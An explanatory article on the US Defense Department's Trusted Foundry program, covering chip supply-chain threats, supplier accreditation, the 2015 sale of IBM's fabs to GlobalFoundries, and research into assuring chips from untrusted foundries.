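# Trusted Foundry Accreditation and US Defense Microelectronics Assurance

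## What chip assurance protects and how the US program began

The US Department of Defense uses the Trusted Foundry program to accredit companies that design, make and test chips for military systems. The program also pays a commercial foundry, or fab, to make these chips in small numbers. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The department, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, started the program in 2004 with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. The program's aim is assurance, which means justified confidence that a chip performs its function when needed, does nothing else, and does not expose protected information.

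The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the defense agency that manages the program, still uses a definition of trust from 2004. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* page defines trust as confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. The capital-T "Trusted" label means only that a supplier has passed that assessment. The assessment looks at people and processes because many people handle a chip before it reaches its user, and the finished chip reveals very little about its history.

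### The life of a custom chip

The program office, the Defense Department team that buys a military radio, for example, decides what the radio must do but seldom specifies the chip that encrypts its traffic. The designers of a subsystem usually do that. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, wrote in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) that even prime contractors, the companies holding the main contract, knew little about where their chips came from. Anyone who can edit the specification can weaken the chip before circuit design begins. Design requirements are one of 18 categories in NSA's catalog of threats to custom chips, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

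Engineers then describe the chip's logic in code, and design software turns the code into a layout of transistors and wires. They usually license ready-made circuit blocks from other companies (third-party IP) and follow a kit of rules for the chosen foundry's process. The whole design now exists in readable form, so an insider, or an intruder on the company's network, can copy or change it. A licensed block or the design software can also add circuitry that the designers did not ask for.

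The company that designs a chip usually also verifies it, by simulating the design and comparing its behavior with the specification. This can miss a hidden function that responds only to one rare input, and a dishonest verifier can overlook one that does show up. The design house then sends out a layout file containing the shapes for every layer of the chip. Under the Trusted Access Program Office's *Foundry Flow*, the government's current arrangement with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, the customer is responsible for all design work and enters the process by handing over that file.

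A mask shop converts the file into photomasks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer, like photographic negatives. Its staff have the chip's complete geometry and can copy or alter it. The Defense Science Board rated design and mask making "very high risk" because both involve direct access to the design database.

The foundry projects light through the masks onto silicon wafers and builds each chip layer by layer, depositing and etching material. At this stage, someone could substitute different chips, run extra wafers for private sale, or change the process. Process changes are hard to notice, and the Defense Science Board warned that subtle shifts in process settings or line spacing can drastically shorten a component's life.

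Technicians test the wafer, slice it into single chips (dies) and package them for mounting on circuit boards. Muldavin describes this sequence in slides on GlobalFoundries' manufacturing. Another company often does the packaging, and in 2005 nearly all packaging was done abroad. Chips can also be diverted at this stage. At a 2016 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), Brett Hamilton of the Naval Surface Warfare Center said that one type of counterfeit is a chip that fails the factory's test and then reaches the black market.

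The contractor or a defense laboratory next loads the chip's firmware, settings and, for this radio, encryption keys. An attacker at this step can replace what is loaded without altering the silicon. The radio may then serve for decades. Depots buy replacement chips, sometimes of a type long out of production, and every purchase or redesign can introduce a bad part. An enemy who captures the radio can take the chip apart to copy it.

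The 2004 program set out to protect only the foundry's steps in this sequence; accreditation of design houses, mask shops, packagers and testers came later. The task force considered inspecting the finished chip, which would be simpler than guarding every step. Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, told the task force that nondestructive testing was unlikely to work. Testing every signal a complex chip might receive is probably intractable, and imaging would have to resolve nanometer-scale features through the package and the upper layers. The Defense Science Board concluded that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering reliably finds an alteration, and that nobody can add trust to a chip after fabrication. Even so, Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008) reported that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had hired three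 vendors for a program on how far buyers can trust the source of a chip.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Assurance covers three properties, which *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (Glum, 2024) defines for defense purposes. Confidentiality means that adversaries cannot learn the chip's design or intended use. Integrity means that the chip does what it was designed to do and nobody has covertly added other functions, such as a kill switch or a back door. Availability, which Glum calls accessibility, means that the Department of Defense can get the chip when it needs it.

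An alleged breach of confidentiality came to light in Taiwan in March 2002, when prosecutors were reportedly investigating whether a former manager at the foundry company TSMC had sold trade secrets by e-mail to a Chinese firm. The secrets concerned TSMC's own manufacturing process, but a customer's layout file could be e-mailed out in the same way.

The most feared threat to a chip's integrity is the Trojan horse, a circuit that an adversary has hidden in the design. According to Villasenor (2016), a Trojan could send out data while the chip appears to work normally, corrupt data inside the chip, or stop the chip altogether. Hamilton described more mundane failures to the National Academies workshop. Dealers sell used chips as new, and unknown foundries make clones from stolen or reverse-engineered designs. A clone may mimic the original but function differently. In both cases the remedy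 is expensive because a bad chip, unlike infected software, can't simply be wiped clean and has to be found and replaced.

In September 1999, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake briefly interrupted chip availability by shutting every factory in Hsinchu, the center of Taiwan's chip industry. The plants restarted within weeks. The Defense Science Board thought that if the damage had been serious, the resulting competition for manufacturing capacity would have taken years to resolve, and the Defense Department would have had little leverage to get its own chips made.

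A measure that secures one of these properties may do nothing for another. Stockpiling spare chips improves availability, but if the chips come from a bad lot, all the spares will be bad. Encrypting the layout file protects it from theft on its way to the foundry, but the foundry must decrypt the file and can then change it. Moving production to the United States shortens the supply line, but Glum points out that American fabrication does not by itself prevent defects or spyware.

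Marie Mak of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, told a House subcommittee that the department's own strategy dealt with integrity ("keeping malicious content out") and confidentiality, but not with the danger of depending on a single supplier. IBM had been the only source of leading-edge trusted chips since 2004, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015). If IBM had decided to stop making them, the department would have lost its supply, however secure the chips were.

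### Custom chips, FPGAs and catalog parts

How much an attacker can do also depends on the kind of chip. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one application. Its layout contains the secret function, and the people who make it can often guess who ordered it. The Defense Science Board considered mission-critical ASICs the type of chip most at risk of corruption.

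An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a commercial chip whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture. The foundry makes the same blank part for every buyer and never sees the military design. The risk moves to the configuration file and the tools that produce it. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), a guide to protecting FPGAs, lists attacks in which an adversary swaps the file on the target device or substitutes a doctored version of the design software. The blank chip is also intricate and hard to validate.

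FPGAs also perform worse than custom chips (ASICs). In a comparison Lockheed Martin gave the task force for one space system, the ASIC version took $30 million and 27 months to develop, while the FPGA version took $1.5 million and 5 months. But the FPGA version drew 4,200 watts, compared with 2,600 for the ASIC version, and weighed 412 pounds, compared with 260. On a satellite, the extra power and weight can be reason enough to choose the custom chip, whatever the supply risk.

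Most chips in modern weapons are commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) parts, which manufacturers develop without defense requirements and sell to anyone. Their main protection is anonymity, because a saboteur who cannot tell which memory chip will end up in a missile will struggle to target it. This protection is partial, as the Defense Science Board conceded, and it does nothing against counterfeits.

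Defense rules differ on which chips count as custom. The requirement to buy from accredited suppliers applies to chips custom-made for a military use, which in practice means ASICs. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), which grades the protection a chip needs, also counts FPGAs as custom components because their function is custom even if the silicon is not.

### Why foundries do not compete for defense orders

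The military share of the chip market was 1 to 2 percent in 2004, down from 7 percent in the 1970s. The Defense Science Board used an estimate of $3.6 billion in defense-related purchases, including even the chips in ordinary office computers, in a world market of $214 billion. Custom chips came to perhaps $300–400 million, a figure the board's task force called crude and probably too high.

Small orders are a problem because so much of the cost is fixed. A set of masks for the 90-nanometer process, then the most advanced, cost more than $1 million whether the customer wanted five wafers or fifty thousand. Some defense designs need only a few wafers in their whole production life. The department also could not sensibly build its own leading-edge plant. In testimony, Cohen (2007) gave a rule of thumb that a fab needs yearly revenue of three times its capital cost, so a $5 billion plant needs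 $15 billion a year. The department and its suppliers were buying about $1 billion of military and aerospace chips annually, plus perhaps $2–4 billion of commercial ones.

Weapons stay in service for decades, but commercial foundries retire a process when its customers move to newer ones. By the time a complex system enters production, its chips are often mainstream or already obsolete, and replacing one with a newer design requires testing and requalifying the system around it. The department therefore wants small lots of both the newest chips, for research, and very old ones, for maintenance. Glum reports that suppliers delay such orders or fail to fill them. Even carmakers, which are far bigger customers, had to delay production during the pandemic when they canceled chip orders and then found supplies tight.

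The task force wanted a national effort to keep advanced fabs in the country. One member, Thomas Hartwick, dissented. He backed a trusted foundry but thought it was not the department's job to remake a healthy and very profitable industry.

### The 2003 memorandum and the IBM contract

The government had its own fab for its most secret chips, the Special Processing Laboratory, which NSA opened in 1990 and National Semiconductor ran, according to Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*. The fab fell behind as chip technology advanced, and the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005) put the cost of the first upgrade at $1.7 billion, more than NSA could afford. Meanwhile, commercial fabs were moving to East Asia, and a Senate statement in the Congressional Record (June 2003) warned that the country would lose reliable access to high-end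 chips from trusted sources.

On October 10, 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz issued the Defense Trusted Integrated Circuits Strategy memorandum. It had five goals: identify suitable facilities, identify the products that need them, find near-term solutions, start research, and keep the commercial chip industry healthy. The Trusted Foundry program, which followed in 2004, was the near-term solution. NSA set up the Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) to run it and signed a contract with IBM, the only US-based company able to supply leading-edge chips on the terms the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies needed.

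The agreement gave the government ten one-year options, running through fiscal year 2013, though accounts usually call it a ten-year contract. Under its "take or pay" terms, the government paid a fixed sum each year for prototype runs, production runs and licensed circuit blocks. It could trade one for another within the total, but it lost any access it had not used by the end of the year. IBM agreed to give two years' notice before retiring a process, so that programs could place a last order. The government also paid for secure communications equipment and for the changes needed to clear IBM's plants in Burlington, Vermont, and East Fishkill, New York, for work classified up to Secret.

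The department planned to spend $30 million in fiscal 2005 on the arrangement, which gave a small customer access to a modern fab. The Defense Science Board considered it a good start but only a temporary measure. *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons* (Markoff, 2009) reported that, six years after the memorandum, secure US facilities were making only about 2 percent of the more than $3.5 billion of chips bought each year for military equipment. That share was worth about $70 million, which, if all of it went on custom chips, was roughly a fifth of the task force's generous estimate for that category.

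Sources date the program's start to 2003 or 2004, depending on whether they count from the memorandum or the contract. Some official slides instead place it after IBM sold its chip factories in 2015, but a 2008 NSA web page for the Trusted Access Program Office already describes the IBM contract and its yearly options.

Three bodies now share the work:

- DMEA accredits trusted suppliers, manages the Trusted Foundry program and makes old chips that industry no longer will.
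- TAPO, which moved from NSA to DMEA in 2016, runs the contracts that give government programs access to accredited foundries.
- The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), which the department chartered in 2015 on the instructions of Congress, is a network of defense organizations that helps programs find and fix weaknesses in their hardware and software.

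## Buying from an accredited supplier and becoming one

A program office that needs a new chip first has to find out whether it must buy from a DMEA-accredited supplier. DoD Instruction 5200.44, which dates from 2012, sets the rule. Under the current version, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), the requirement depends on the system the chip goes into and on whether the chip was designed or adapted for the military.

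### Which chips the rule covers

The instruction protects what it calls "applicable systems", which are:

- national security systems, as federal law defines them
- systems that the department rates high-impact for confidentiality, integrity or availability
- other systems that a senior official of a military service or agency judges critical to military or intelligence missions
- systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense, protected satellite communications and a few similar purposes, where the heads of services and agencies give them priority.

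The legal definition of a national security system includes equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, so the electronics of almost any weapon qualify. The program's engineers then carry out a criticality analysis, in which they list the system's missions, break them down into functions, and trace each function to the hardware and software that performs it. The components they identify need protection, whether custom or commercial, and so do their spares.

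In applicable systems, the Department of Defense requires an accredited supplier only for chip products and services that are "custom designed, custom manufactured" or "tailored for a specific DoD military end use". Because the rule covers services, it applies to design houses, mask shops, packagers and testers as well as foundries.

A missile's guidance section might contain an ASIC that the contractor designed to process signals from the missile's seeker. Because the missile is a weapon and the chip is made only for it, the program has to buy the design work, masks, wafers, packaging and testing from accredited suppliers.

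The program can use ordinary channels to buy the commercial FPGA that sits beside the ASIC, because nobody designed the blank part for the military. The FPGA's configuration file is harder to classify, since an engineer who writes it is arguably providing a chip-related service tailored to a military use. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2023) quotes an older version of the instruction that suggested this work was not covered. That version described the covered chips as "generally referred to as application-specific integrated circuits" and mentioned FPGAs only in a separate clause about managing supply-chain risk. The 2024 text contains neither passage, although DMEA still quotes the older wording about ASICs on its website.

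The third chip is a processor from a manufacturer's catalog. The program can also buy this one from an unaccredited source, even if the missile cannot steer without it. The program must still assess the supplier, guard against counterfeits and test for weaknesses, because a commercial part can be a critical component. It might need an accredited source if the manufacturer altered the processor for the missile, for example by putting it in a special package, since that would be tailoring. Read literally, the 2024 wording requires an accredited source for tailored chips even outside applicable systems, which the older wording did not.

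The rule applies to one in three chips in this example missile. According to the U.S. Air Force, programs develop custom chips only as a last resort, so the share is likely to be much smaller in real weapons.

### Contracts and exceptions

The instruction binds the department's organizations but not its contractors. Chesebrough, whose firm does outreach for DMEA, points out that a program office therefore has to write the requirement into the statement of work and contract clauses, and that the prime contractor has to pass it down to the subcontractors, who often choose the chips.

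A chip ordered from an accredited company may not be Trusted. Many of these companies also run commercial lines and use them unless the customer asks for the Trusted flow. Chesebrough (2022), in *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, tells buyers to request the Trusted flow explicitly at each stage. A program can contract with each supplier itself or hire an accredited broker to arrange the sequence of suppliers.

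The instruction allows an exception "when a trusted supplier is not available". The head of the military service or agency must then approve the purchase after considering the risk and the possible countermeasures, including testing, intelligence reports on the supplier, and the department's legal power to exclude risky sources. The instruction does not define "available". A program has a clear case for an exception if it wants a chip on a process that no accredited foundry offers. If an accredited foundry offers an older process that would make the chip slower or heavier, the program has to argue that this foundry does not count as available. The GPS program is among those that have asked for relief from the rule.

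### What the 2025 instruction adds

In June 2025 the Department of Defense issued a second instruction, 5200.50, which covers only microelectronics. The instruction, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), lists three approaches that services and agencies may use, singly or together: accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance, and risk-based methods that the head of the service or agency approves.

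Evidence-based assurance means justified confidence that comes from "a risk-informed, logical evaluation of evidence supported by data". The evaluation must consider the chip's security features, the results of testing and verification, precautions against counterfeits, how the program manages licensed circuit designs, and whether it uses an accredited supplier. Accreditation thus becomes one piece of evidence to be weighed with the others.

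The new instruction keeps the rule that services and agencies must buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available", so good test data alone doesn't excuse a program from using a suitable accredited foundry. The requirements are less clear when no such foundry exists. Instruction 5200.44 requires approval from the head of the service or agency in that case, but 5200.50 lists evidence-based assurance separately from the methods that need such approval. A program with strong evidence could argue that it doesn't need approval, though getting it would probably be safer.

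The change may matter more for the FPGA and the processor. Nobody had to buy these from an accredited supplier, but the department now has a named method for justifying confidence in them. The instruction sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough and leaves DMEA to establish procedures and criteria. In March 2026 officials were still explaining the policy and collecting comments on it. GOMACTech's *Technical Program*, the schedule of a conference on government microelectronics, includes a half-day workshop where participants would try evidence-based assurance on specific cases.

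### How a supplier becomes accredited

A company seeks accreditation for a specific site and specific services. DMEA sets the criteria and makes the decision. Chesebrough's *Expanding Trusted Microelectronics* says accreditation requires security clearances for both the facility and its personnel. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors that handle classified information, grants these clearances at DMEA's request. DMEA's request helps small chip companies, which cannot sponsor themselves for a facility clearance and may have no classified contract.

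Before clearing a facility, DCSA checks who owns and controls the company. A foreign-owned company can still be cleared, but it may have to accept restrictions that keep the owner away from classified work, such as placing the business under a board of cleared US citizens. Sites outside the United States can also be accredited. In 2017 the accredited sites included an IBM packaging plant in Quebec and a foundry in Sydney, Australia.

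The company also has to show how it will handle Trusted orders. Chesebrough (2024), in *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, lists what accreditation covers besides clearances:

- a quality system, and a configuration system that controls changes to designs and procedures
- a chain-of-custody plan, with written procedures and records
- internal and external audits
- process controls.

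DMEA then audits the procedures, and DCSA inspects the building and its physical security, according to I-Connect007's *Defense Speak Interpreted*, a trade column from about 2020.

An accredited site receives a certificate with an expiry date. The certificate that the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) issued to BAE Systems Electronic Systems, *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), took effect on January 27, 2018, and came up for renewal two years later. The current instruction also requires DMEA to review accreditations every year.

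Accreditation does not automatically carry over to a new owner or a second plant. DMEA first accredited Cypress Semiconductor's Minnesota fab in 2010, and accredited it again in 2017, when its current owner, SkyWater Technology, was founded. SkyWater's packaging plant in Florida later needed its own accreditation, as Defense and Munitions reported.

### Services, categories and numbers

DMEA accredits nine kinds of service. Its website names eight, leaving out mask data parsing, which I-Connect007 includes.

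| Service | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
| Design | Turns a specification into a chip layout |
| Aggregation | Combines several customers' layouts on one set of masks |
| Broker | Places and manages orders with other suppliers for the buyer |
| Mask data parsing | Converts the layout into data for the machine that writes the masks |
| Mask manufacturing | Makes the photomasks |
| Foundry | Builds the chips on wafers |
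| Post-processing | Does further work on finished wafers, such as thinning them or adding solder bumps |
| Packaging and assembly | Mounts the dies in packages that connect to a circuit board |
| Test | Checks wafers, dies or packaged chips against the specification |

Each certificate lists the services it covers. BAE's covers design, aggregation, brokering, packaging and testing, but not foundry work or mask making. A program could have BAE design and package an ASIC under this accreditation, but would need other suppliers to make the masks and wafers.

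The certificate also gives a category. Category 1A corresponds to Mission Assurance Category I, formerly the department's top grade for systems that deployed forces depend on. The Defense Acquisition University's page *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* (2011) traces this link to the start of the program, in interim guidance of January 2004. That guidance began work on a policy under which every Category I system would use only trusted foundries to make its custom chips. In 2014 the department replaced the instruction that defined these grades, but BAE's certificate still cited it in 2018.

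In its announcement, SkyWater called Category 1A the highest level of trust in chip manufacturing. GlobalFoundries' fab in Malta, New York, also holds 1A, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries*, as does the East Fishkill fab that onsemi now owns. Category 1B has covered at least one foundry process that was open only to unclassified work. The category does not indicate how advanced a supplier's technology is, so a plant that packages chips and a modern fab can both hold 1A.

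According to DMEA charts cited in Chesebrough's 2023 slides, there were 83 accredited suppliers on September 6, 2023, including 16 foundries, with 193 accredited services among them. Suppliers are counted by the code the government assigns to each business location, so a company with several sites appears more than once. The total has changed little, from 78 in about 2020 to 80 in September 2022. By comparison, DCSA supervised about 13,000 cleared contractor facilities, according to I-Connect007.

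For any one chip, a buyer has far fewer options than these totals suggest. Several accredited foundries belong to defense contractors or national laboratories, and some work in materials such as gallium arsenide, which suits radio and radar chips but not large digital ones. There were even fewer options for mask making. In 2017, the dozens of accredited design houses had only two accredited sites that could make their masks, a Photronics plant in Texas and GlobalFoundries' plant in Burlington, Vermont.

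### Ordering chips through TAPO

A program that needs a foundry can use the Trusted Access Program Office's contract with GlobalFoundries U.S. 2, the GlobalFoundries subsidiary that does this work, instead of negotiating its own. The office has yearly options on the company's facilities through 2033 and is reviewing other possible sources. According to Chesebrough's 2023 slides, prices reflect the combined demand of government customers, and the contract guarantees access regardless of project size. A program that needs only five wafers therefore shares some of the other customers' bargaining power.

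The customer first picks a manufacturing process and receives its process design kit, which engineers load into their design software. The kit contains the foundry's layout rules and models of how its transistors behave. The Trusted Access Program Office also supplies circuit blocks that it has already bought for GlobalFoundries' processes. Most of these blocks are designed with margins for the military temperature range, which is wider than commercial chips usually need.

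Sellers of licensed blocks sometimes want to deliver only an outline of the circuit and its connections, to keep the contents secret. The Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) and GlobalFoundries have insisted on full views, so that worried customers can inspect the circuit themselves. TAPO also warns that obtaining a block can involve separate rounds of commercial terms, nondisclosure and license agreements, technical requirements and development, and advises customers to treat this as a step that could delay the whole chip.

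The foundry accepts the finished layout in either of two standard file formats, GDSII or OASIS. The chip can then go through one of three kinds of run:

- **Multi-project wafer.** Several customers' designs share one set of masks and one batch of wafers. If ten designs split a $1 million mask set equally, each would pay $100,000. The customer typically receives a small number of separate dies, enough to see whether the design works.
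- **Dedicated prototype.** One design fills the wafers. The customer pays for all the masks and typically receives whole wafers.
- **Production.** The foundry makes the finished design in either low or high volume.

In both kinds of prototype run, the silicon typically arrives functionally untested. The foundry has followed its process, but nobody has checked that the chip computes what its designers intended. TAPO can arrange what it describes as limited packaging and testing. Otherwise, the customer has to find suppliers for these steps.

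The customer also chooses how the foundry handles the order. Chesebrough lists commercial, export-controlled and Trusted flows for all of GlobalFoundries' commercially available technologies. The export-controlled flow follows US arms-export regulations, which restrict who may see the design in order to keep military technology from foreigners, but do not require an accredited chain of custody. A chip bought through TAPO's contract is therefore Trusted only if the customer chooses the Trusted flow.

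### What accreditation checks, and how the chain breaks

The Trusted flow centers on the chain of custody, a continuous record of who acquired, moved, handled and disposed of the material. Chesebrough describes logging both materials and people, with line-of-sight monitoring of parts as they move. In a fab, a batch of 25 wafers would have 25 entries at each handover, and a broken wafer would have a record of its destruction. An outsider would struggle to remove or add a die without causing a mismatch in the count.

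Clearances reduce the chance that someone inside the plant wants to tamper with the chip, and custody records make tampering harder to hide, but neither measure examines the circuit. If a cleared engineer altered a layout during an authorized work session, the log would look normal, and internal controls on design changes would have to catch the alteration. Some critics therefore argue that accreditation does not verify a chip's integrity. Chesebrough states in slides that the Trusted program "prevents" modification and tampering, a stronger claim than these checks can support.

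Much of the remaining work follows commercial practice. GlobalFoundries offers the Trusted flow on the same technologies it sells to other customers, so a government chip depends on the foundry's ordinary process development and quality control. Customers also rely on industry-standard design software and licensed blocks. DMEA's accredited suppliers have recognized some of these gaps. According to Chesebrough, working teams have been studying trusted third-party circuit designs, trusted configuration files for FPGAs and "end-to-end trust".

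Each supplier's accreditation covers only its own steps, so the chain of custody also depends on every supplier being accredited. Suppose accredited companies design the missile's ASIC, make its masks and fabricate its wafers, but the contractor sends the wafers to an unaccredited packaging firm, perhaps because it is cheaper or has the right package in stock. The audited custody record then ends when the wafers leave the foundry.

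The packaging firm cuts up the wafers, discards the dies that failed wafer testing and mounts the rest. Its employees may have no clearances, and DMEA has not audited how they count or destroy scrap. If 900 dies arrive and 850 packaged chips leave, the contractor has only the firm's word that it shredded the other 50. Someone could have kept a few to copy the design, or put a different die in some of the packages. A failed die might also have ended up among the packaged chips.

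Chips packaged by an unaccredited company are outside the Trusted flow, even if their wafers came from it, and sending them to an accredited test house does not change that. The test house's technicians can find a dead chip, and probably a crude substitute, but the Defense Science Board concluded that electrical testing does not reliably reveal a hidden change. To keep the chips in the Trusted flow, the contractor has to choose an accredited packager before the wafers leave the fab.

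## What happened when IBM sold its fabs

DMEA accredits a site under a particular owner, so a sale can put the supply of Trusted chips in doubt even if nothing changes inside the plant. In October 2014 IBM, then the Department of Defense's only source of leading-edge trusted chips, announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to a sovereign wealth fund of the government of Abu Dhabi and had plants in Germany, Singapore and New York State.

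### Why the contract could not stop the sale

IBM's chip business was losing money. In October 2015, Andre Gudger, the Defense Department's acting head of industrial-base policy, told Congress he recalled an expected loss of $750 million a year (House Armed Services Committee, *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics in Support of U.S. National Security*, 2015). IBM ended up paying GlobalFoundries to take the business. In *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, Coleman (2023), the Air Force's chief scientist, put the payment at $1.5 billion, about two years of those losses.

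The Trusted Foundry contract gave the government no way to stop IBM from leaving. A second agreement had replaced the first in 2014 and could run until 2023, but it was a one-year contract with yearly options. Either side could end it at each renewal, according to *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018), a study by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, on what to do if the supplier left. At the hearing, Representative Jackie Speier asked why the department had accepted these terms for something so important to national security. Kristen Baldwin, a senior systems-engineering official, answered that IBM had been the only bidder in an open competition and would agree only to these terms. Gudger added that no regulator could force a company to stay in a business that was losing money.

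Witnesses and members of Congress gave different accounts of how much warning the department had. Gudger dated the official notification to the second quarter of 2015, months after IBM's public announcement. Representative Joe Wilson pointed out that the trade press had carried rumors of a sale for more than three years. Marie Mak of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote that the department had known about the risk of relying on a single supplier for about a decade but began to act on it only when IBM announced the deal.

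### The review and the new subsidiary

The sale went before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. The Defense Department is a voting member. The committee's work is confidential, and Gudger would not confirm that it had reviewed the sale. However, the hearing's chair, Vicky Hartzler, said the committee had approved the sale.

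The review led GlobalFoundries to form a separate American subsidiary, GlobalFoundries U.S. 2, for the former IBM plants in Burlington, Vermont, and East Fishkill, New York. The subsidiary signed a Special Security Agreement, which limits what a foreign owner can see and control. The Defense Security Service, the agency that then handled facility clearances, added its own requirements on visitors, export controls and joint business with the parent company.

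The sale closed in July 2015. The Trusted Access Program Office then transferred the rest of IBM's contract to the subsidiary on the same terms, including the yearly options. DMEA granted an interim accreditation, and the Defense Security Service granted an interim clearance. Many of the same employees kept running the same processes, and an IBM business unit that was not part of the sale stayed on to oversee security.

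The existing contract required the plants to remain trusted suppliers only until March 31, 2016, and it secured access to the former IBM processes until June 2017, with an option to extend. Trade publications were also reporting that Chinese-controlled investors might buy a controlling share of GlobalFoundries. The department told Congress that it was watching these reports and that the subsidiary, as a cleared contractor, would have to disclose any such deal.

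### What the GAO and the House hearing found

Mak counted 64 accredited suppliers in the trusted supplier program in August 2014, of which only 16 could make chips. Among those, only IBM offered a process below 90 nanometers, which had been the most advanced size ten years earlier. At the hearing, Baldwin said that 22 accredited foundries could offer full service "similar to" IBM's. They could perform similar steps but could not make chips as advanced as IBM's, and Hartzler soon objected that only IBM had been a leading-edge supplier.

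A survey of the foundry contract's customers found 139 programs using GlobalFoundries U.S. 2, of which 120 needed Trusted services. Gudger's opening statement put the cost of losing the plants at more than $1 billion for the Defense Department, while a later written answer from the department put it at hundreds of millions. Neither included a calculation. A billion dollars spread over 120 programs would be about $8 million each, which is plausible given that defense contractors told the GAO they expected a move to another supplier, if one existed, to take years and cost at least millions of dollars in redesign. A move requires a new layout, new masks and new tests of the system around the chip.

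Despite this dependence, the government was a small customer. It paid contractors about $65 million a year for Trusted services. The Potomac Institute estimated that by 2018 the contract brought in less than 2 percent of GlobalFoundries' revenue, and the company had not made a profit since its founding in 2009.

Gudger was comfortable that programs could get what they needed through 2017, but Mak was not convinced that the agreements would secure access even for the next year. In 2018 the Potomac Institute was still warning that the department was at "very high risk" of soon losing its supplier. The supply held, as Gudger had expected, and GlobalFoundries was still doing the work when the second contract ended. The risk was still real, because the company could have left at any renewal and the department had no replacement ready.

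### The options

The department first prepared for a shortage by asking the military services and intelligence agencies in November 2015 to adjust their 2018 to 2020 budgets to allow for lifetime buys, in which a program orders all the chips it will ever need before a manufacturing process is shut down. A lifetime buy suits a finished design in a weapon that will not change much, but it doesn't help with chips still in development. The program also has to guess how many spares it will use over decades. Gudger considered stockpiling generally ineffective for microelectronics because chips become obsolete before anyone uses them.

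A government-owned fab would have given the department the most control. Officials estimated that building a domestic plant for 65 to 45 nm chips, or upgrading an existing one, would cost $500 million to $2 billion, depending on what was already there. The higher figure equals about 30 years of spending on Trusted services, and the processes were already several generations old. According to Gudger, bringing a fab up to the state of the art cost $5–10 billion, and the owner would need to spend heavily again every few years. The department did plan to expand DMEA's own small-scale chipmaking, and it was negotiating to transfer the rights to some former IBM processes to DMEA or other foundries.

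Using several commercial suppliers would have avoided another single point of failure, but there were few to choose from. Baldwin said the number of leading-edge foundries had fallen from about ten to about four in a decade. Three companies made state-of-the-art chips in the United States (GlobalFoundries, Intel and Samsung), and only GlobalFoundries was in the program. No domestic company could replace all of IBM's product lines by itself, so the department expected to need a mix of sources.

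Cost was an obstacle even where a supplier existed. Brett Hamilton of the Naval Surface Warfare Center cited an industry estimate that designing one custom chip at 10 nm would cost more than $300 million. Few defense programs could afford that, which is why many bought commercial FPGAs, whose makers can spread the design cost over many customers.

The remaining option was to make untrusted fabs safe to use. In 2018, the Potomac Institute compared five plans: rebidding the contract, building a government fab, buying the GlobalFoundries plants, relying on commercial parts, and split fabrication. It judged them on trust, product range, long-term viability, time to production, and cost. It recommended split fabrication, as it had in a 2015 study.

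In split fabrication, a commercial foundry builds the transistors on the wafer, and a secure government facility then adds the metal wiring that connects them. The foundry never receives the complete design, and what a chip does depends on how its transistors are connected, so the foundry would struggle to place a useful Trojan in it. The government would avoid the cost of building and constantly updating a full fab, and could in principle change transistor suppliers.

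The plan has weaknesses. A foundry may be able to guess some of the connections from where the transistors sit. Even without knowing the design, it could make transistors that wear out early. The foundry would also have to agree to hand over half-finished wafers to a customer that orders very few of them. The government plant would have to match its wiring to each supplier's process. In 2018 the department had not carried out all of the institute's 2015 recommendations, and the institute said there was still no plan for what to do if GlobalFoundries were lost.

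### Research on using any foundry

The research agencies had a more ambitious aim. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the department was developing several technologies that would let it order classified chips from any foundry, and that it hoped to use leading-edge processes at multiple fabs by 2019. Baldwin had outlined such work to Congress in 2015, including better tools for analyzing where a part came from and what it does, sensors that identify a chip and record tampering, and design methods that make it easier to move production between foundries.

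Three DARPA programs addressed different stages of a chip's life. TRUST, for which DARPA had hired three vendors by 2008, looked for changes to the circuit. One of its methods was to strip a finished chip layer by layer, photograph each layer, reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the layout the designers sent out. This destroys the chip, so a laboratory can examine only samples. Chips made from the same masks share a layout, so a sample should reveal an altered mask, but it would miss a different die slipped into a few of the packages.

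Modern chips have so many transistors that this kind of inspection is very hard. At the hearing, Hamilton passed around a counterfeit part with about a million transistors and said that the largest commercial chip had 20 billion. Speier had suggested that a kill switch might need only 1,000, which would be one in every 20 million on the largest chip. Hamilton said defense laboratories could already do this analysis for a few customers, but "we can't really test our way out of this problem."

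DARPA began SHIELD in 2014 to detect counterfeit parts. Its researchers set out to make a chip about a tenth of a millimeter across, costing less than a cent, that a manufacturer could place inside an ordinary part's package. The chip holds an encryption key and sensors that register tampering. An inspector reads it with a probe and checks the response with a server. This can expose a recycled or cloned part anywhere in the supply chain, but a part would still pass as genuine if the foundry had altered its main circuit before packaging.

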